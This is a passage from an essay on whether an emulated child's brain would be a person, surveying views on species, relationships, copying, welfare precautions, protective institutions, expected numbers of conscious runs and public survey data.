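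Nobody accepts this excuse from Ana and Vijay, and it is no better from a laboratory that wants to stop paying for electricity. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that making such a being increases what its makers owe it. They suggest that these duties most resemble those of a parent, or even a god, because whoever runs a simulated world can change its inhabitants' moods, send them disasters and return them to an earlier save point. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* likewise includes the principle that how a being came to exist doesn't affect its moral status.

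### Species, relationships and babies

The other obvious difference is that the emulated girl isn't biologically human. Many people think every human being is a person simply by being human. This view has the great advantage of covering every human, whatever they can or can't do, and it excludes all emulations.

Schwitzgebel and Garza answer with a story about a society in which some people have artificial brains that work just like natural ones, though neither they nor their friends know it. If a scan one day revealed who these people were, it would be cruel to start treating them as less than persons, since nothing about their thoughts or friendships would have changed. Few people could treat a friend of twenty years that way because of a scan. A defender of species membership can reply that the story assumes the artificial brains are conscious. It does, but the defender was supposed to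 give a reason to deny personhood even to a conscious emulation.

Another view is that people become persons through their relationships. Parents name a baby, talk to her and make plans for her long before she can do much in return. On this view, the emulated girl has a strong claim to be a person, because her mother reads to her and her father loses to her at cards. An identical emulation that nobody visited would have a much weaker claim, yet it is hard to believe that she would matter less because she was lonely. The view can also include too much, since Jang Ji-sung spoke lovingly to the virtual likeness of her daughter without making it a person.

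Schwitzgebel and Garza consider a harsher version, based on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which strangers owe one another nothing until they agree on common rules. On this view, we and visiting aliens could kill one another without doing wrong. Schwitzgebel and Garza find this odious. It is especially unsuitable for children, who don't negotiate such agreements.

Philosophers who reject both species and relationships usually look to abilities such as reasoning, planning or awareness of oneself. The emulated girl has most of these if she has a mind at all. She plans her moves at cards, and she knows that she is the one who will be tired tomorrow. (A very demanding test, such as Schapiro's settled principles, could still exclude her, but it would exclude biological children as well.)

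A newborn has hardly any of these abilities. People who favour species membership take this as proof that the tests are wrong, since a newborn is obviously a person. Some people who favour abilities reply that the *potential* to reason counts, and a healthy baby has that. Others accept that newborns aren't yet persons and protect them for different reasons, such as their capacity to suffer, and others say that a baby counts because she belongs to a kind whose typical members can reason. Schwitzgebel and Garza avoid the dispute by comparing AIs with ordinary human beings and setting such cases aside, which is sensible for their purposes but doesn't help with an emulated baby.

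The table gives the results for three children, assuming that both emulations are conscious.

| What makes someone a person | Biological newborn | Emulated newborn | Emulated girl of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belonging to the human species | Yes | No | No |
| Having the right relationships | Yes, if someone cares for her | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, through her parents |
| Being able to reason and plan | No | No | Yes, on most tests |
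| Having the potential to reason | Yes | Only if the model can learn | Yes, since she already does |
| Belonging to a kind that typically reasons | Yes | Depends on whether her kind is "human organism" or "human mind" | Depends on the same thing |

If the emulated newborn can learn, no test in the table accepts the biological newborn and rejects the emulated one because of a difference between their minds. Anyone who wants to separate them has to rely on biology. That position is consistent, but it needs a better defence than that babies are precious, because the emulated baby might be just as frightened and just as fond of her mother's voice.

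### If there is another copy

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) suggests a difference other than species between an emulation and a living brain. Anyone with access to the computer can copy an emulation perfectly, while it may be impossible to copy a living brain that well. Quantum physics makes it impossible to copy an unknown quantum state exactly, and Aaronson explores the idea that human choices depend on such states, though he says he remains sceptical of it.

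Aaronson calls the moral objection to this project possibly the most pressing, because he doesn't want to be the man who shoots a robot while it pleads for its life. His answer is to oppose the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. Such destruction is worse when what is lost was valuable, took a long time to make and is hard to replace. This explains why murder is wrong, and why it was wrong to burn the Library of Alexandria. He thinks deleting an emulation while another copy exists is at worst like damaging property, but deleting the last copy should count as murder. He likes this rule because a court could apply it without deciding whether emulations are conscious.

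It works reasonably well for a backup made this morning. If a technician deletes the emulated girl at bedtime and restores the backup, the loss is one day. In an interview in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg calls such losses "partial deaths" and thinks they may not be as bad as ordinary deaths. Schwitzgebel and Garza also suspect that if one being split into five and one of them died ten minutes later, it would be less of a tragedy than the death of someone unique. But copies diverge. After a year apart, the emulated girls *A* and *B* have different friends and jokes, and deleting either would destroy something the other doesn't have.

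The rule has two serious problems. It covers only loss, so it doesn't forbid hurting a copy. Someone could frighten the emulated girl for an hour and then restore her from the backup, and the only knowledge lost would be her memory of being frightened. The rule also gives the wrong result for babies. A newborn has had little time to acquire unique knowledge, so killing her would apparently be a smaller crime than killing a professor. Aaronson's rule is a good reason to keep backups, and perhaps to punish some deletions more lightly, but it doesn't show that a child with a backup isn't a person.

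### Assuming that she might feel it

The laboratory has to decide how to treat the emulated girl while it is unsettled whether she is a person. Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, proposes assuming that any emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treating it accordingly. The staff can follow this rule without believing that the emulation is conscious, and they don't need to invent a new ethics for software. They would give an emulated mouse the care due to a mouse, and before doing anything to the emulated girl, they can ask whether they would do it to a living child of eight.

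Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Painkillers would be fine for the girl's grazed knee, but leaving out her pain system would break his rule, because no doctor would permanently remove a healthy child's ability to feel pain.

The rule becomes hard to follow when an emulation is damaged. If it would be wrong to let a living patient die, Sandberg thinks it would also be wrong to shut down her emulation. He worries that laboratories could accumulate many damaged emulations that use a great deal of computing power and have no realistic hope of a cure. He isn't sure whether the laboratories could store these patients and try to make a better version. Storage has an advantage over hospital care because the patient doesn't get worse while she waits, but she might wait for ever if nobody wants to pay for the repair.

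Emulations also raise questions that living children do not. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg has asked whether an emulation has a right to run in real time, so that it can take part in ordinary society. A child on a slow computer would need this, because her mother's visits would seem to her to end almost at once.

Sandberg hopes that a human emulation could eventually help settle the matter, because people could ask it whether it was conscious and in pain. That seems too hopeful, since a faithful copy would give the same answers whether or not it was conscious.

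### The first attempts

Sandberg's rule is about emulations that already exist, but the philosopher Thomas Metzinger is more concerned with whether anyone should make them. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he imagines scientists asking for money to engineer human infants with mental disabilities so that they can study how such infants develop, a request that would appall any decent ethics committee. Sloat, in *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, quotes his conclusion from *Being No One* that the first conscious machines could be very like those infants. They would have all sorts of deficits and experience them, and nobody on the committee would represent them.

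Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that nobody can calculate the risk without a good theory of consciousness or suffering, which we lack, and that the harm could be enormous and irreversible. He holds that every being that can suffer matters morally, however unintelligent it is, but that a being must have a conscious model of itself to experience suffering as its own, and so to suffer at all. A copy of an eight-year-old's brain would presumably include such a model if it was conscious at all, but it is less clear whether a copy of a newborn's would.

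One reply, *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), argues that the case for the ban, as Metzinger states it, is unsound and rests on a category error. A more practical worry is that a ban would also stop some research that might tell us what suffering is. Metzinger recognises this, and admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might produce the first case of it.

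His comparison with infants fits brain emulation especially well, because a laboratory is unlikely to get a brain right the first time. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds by averaging the scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her mind is barely coherent. After the equivalent of several million years of adjustments, she is in a state like dreaming or psychosis, and plausibly has feelings. It takes about another million years before she can think clearly. The company then erases her memory whenever she makes a choice it dislikes, and keeps returning her to a moment when she feels fresh from a holiday, because she gets more done then.

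Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating systems like Emma, and that companies should delay them until they can treat them properly. The girl's laboratory doesn't want to put her to work, and it starts from one brain rather than an average of thousands, so it should need far fewer adjustments. It would still have to make some faulty versions along the way. An adult volunteer could agree to that risk in advance and might be able to describe what was wrong. A muddled copy of an eight-year-old might only scream, and the engineers might record the scream as noise in the motor output. That is a strong reason not to make a child one of the first people emulated, even if her parents are begging for it.

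### Who would protect her

Even if the laboratory gets a good copy running and promises to look after her, she depends completely on that promise. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, uses a definition on which someone is vulnerable to you if she needs something to flourish, only you can provide it, and you are free to withhold it. The emulated girl needs electricity, company and a working body, and one laboratory controls all three.

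Chomanski compares the vulnerability of emulations to that of very small children, except that an emulation may remain this vulnerable all its life. To test whether creating such a being is acceptable, he imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. But the child will have a device in his body that lets one man, Balthasar, change his moods and intelligence or kill him at the press of a button. Balthasar may accept the offer if everyone in his world always acts justly, but he must refuse if everyone there enjoys cruelty. In a world like ours, Chomanski says, the answer depends on what keeps Balthasar in check.

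Chomanski has doubts about each of the checks he considers. The state could license people who want to create emulations, but companies with money at stake might capture the licensing board. It could send inspectors, but he cites studies in which compulsory reporting and official investigations had no measurable effect on the wellbeing of living children. Sandberg has suggested giving emulations legal ownership of their own hardware, but Chomanski replies that ordinary, fallible people would still have to enforce that right.

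His preferred solution is competition. Emulations could earn money, pay a protection agency to watch over them, and switch agencies if it did a bad job. They might even choose their citizenship, so that governments competed for their taxes.

None of this is much use to an eight-year-old girl, who can't earn a living or sign a contract. Her parents could hire the agency for her, but then the agency would have to please her parents. If they wanted her reset every night so that she never grew up, an agency competing for their business might offer to do it. Chomanski also proposes letting outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals and keep part of the damages, which would suit the girl better. He notes that these outsiders would profit from finding abuse, and suggests that insurance companies might help to prevent it. A court-appointed guardian who didn't work for the laboratory and wasn't related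 to the girl would be a useful addition, though Chomanski would probably object that the guardian would need oversight too.

### A thousand runs

The number of emulations affects how much is at stake, and it could become large very quickly. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that exact copies of software are easy to make if there is hardware to run them on. The laboratory could start the girl's model 1,000 times, in 1,000 separate houses where different things happen.

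The following numbers are invented, and only show how the reasoning works. Say there is a probability of 0.5 that the right organisation is enough for consciousness. If it is, say there is a probability of 0.4 that this copy is faithful enough. The probability that any one run is a conscious child is then

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2,

and the expected number of conscious children is

1,000 × 0.2 = 200.

All the runs use the same model on the same kind of computer, so if organisation is enough and the copy is good, every one of them is conscious, and otherwise none of them is. The figure of 200 is a probability-weighted average of those two outcomes. It doesn't mean that 200 houses have a child in them and 800 don't.

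| | Runs that stand or fall together | Runs that are separate gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of conscious children | 200 | 200 |
| Chance that there are none | 80% | Practically zero |
| What would probably happen | Either none or 1,000 | Roughly 175 to 225 |

If the laboratory shuts down 999 of the 1,000 runs, it reduces the number of children it might be wronging, but the chance that it is wronging somebody stays at 20%. A single discovery about consciousness could settle all 1,000 cases.

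If the laboratory had scanned 1,000 different children, the runs' chances of being conscious would be only partly linked. The runs would share the uncertainty about organisation, but some copies might be better than others. The laboratory would then have a 50% chance of creating no conscious children and a 50% chance of creating about 400, which still averages 200. If the copies would all fail for the same reason, such as missing chemistry, then again either all the runs would be conscious or none would.

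The answer is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. A firm follower of Searle might replace 0.5 with 0.01, which would lower the expected number of children to four. The calculation also leaves out bad copies that are conscious in some garbled way, which are the ones Metzinger worries about most. And it counts every run as a separate life. If all 1,000 houses were identical in every detail, it would be fair to ask, as Kent does about repeated lives, whether they contained 1,000 children or the same childhood 1,000 times.

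### The cost of being too kind

Treating every run as a child because there is a one-in-five chance that it is one can also hurt people if the run is not a child. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, describes the choice as catastrophic. If we give full rights to systems that might be persons, we may sacrifice real human interests for nothing, and if we don't, we may do terrible wrongs to real persons.

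Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine ASIMO, a cute walking robot made by Honda, falling off a ship along with a human stranger. The robot cries out that it is dying, and a passenger saves it while the stranger drowns. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend designing machines so that people's emotional reactions fit the machines' real moral status, and not making machines whose status is unclear. An emulated child would go against both recommendations, because her face would move almost anybody whether or not there was a mind behind it, and her moral status would be very unclear.

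Parents who keep an emulation of their dead daughter could lose a lot even if no one's life is at risk. They might spend their evenings in headsets for years while their living son does his homework alone. They might sell the house to pay the laboratory's fees, or never properly grieve for their daughter because something with her voice keeps asking them to come back tomorrow. A company that charged by the month would have a financial incentive to encourage the visits.

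A rough way to compare the two mistakes is to let *H* be the harm of mistreating a conscious child and *C* the cost of caring for a model that feels nothing. With a probability of 0.2, care is worth its expected cost if

0.2 × *H* > 0.8 × *C*,

which means that *H* has to be more than four times *C*. Many precautions pass easily. It costs very little to pause the emulated girl instead of deleting her, to tell her the truth about which of her friends are scripts, or to turn down her pain after a bad fall, and each could spare a conscious child something dreadful. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, similarly urge caution where different theories of morality or consciousness would give very different advice.

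The formula is much less convincing in an emergency. Suppose a building is on fire and a firefighter can save either one living child or a server that holds the only copies of ten runs of the girl. The server contains an expected two children, so under the formula the firefighter should save it. But there is an 80% chance that this would mean leaving a child to burn to save only data. Someone who cares only about expected lives should accept that risk. Most people wouldn't, which is a good reason not to let an invented probability decide who gets rescued, though such a probability can still justify precautions that require little sacrifice.

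### What the public thinks

Laws to protect emulations would need support from people who have never met one. The Sentience Institute, a research group, has asked American adults about this in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports 3,500 responses from one round in 2021 and two in 2023.

In a 2023 survey, 1,169 people rated their moral concern for different kinds of AI on a scale from 1 to 5. "Exact digital copies of human brains" got the highest average, 3.43, up slightly from 3.33 in 2021. AI video game characters averaged 2.46.

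An average of 3.43 is a little above the middle of the scale, which suggests moderate concern and some disagreement. The word "exact" probably raised the average, because it implies that the copying worked, which is one of the main things the girl's parents don't know. But the item doesn't mention a child, and people might feel more concern for a copy of an eight-year-old than for a copy of an adult.

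In the 2021 round, about 82% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from people who would deliberately cause them pain, and about 58% supported a ban on developing sentience in AI. Those answers are fairly consistent, since a ban is one way to prevent anyone from being hurt. But respondents could agree with the statements without having to pay for any protection, such as the electricity needed to run the emulated girl. Chomanski also doubts that voters would make the effort to find out how well a government was protecting emulations.
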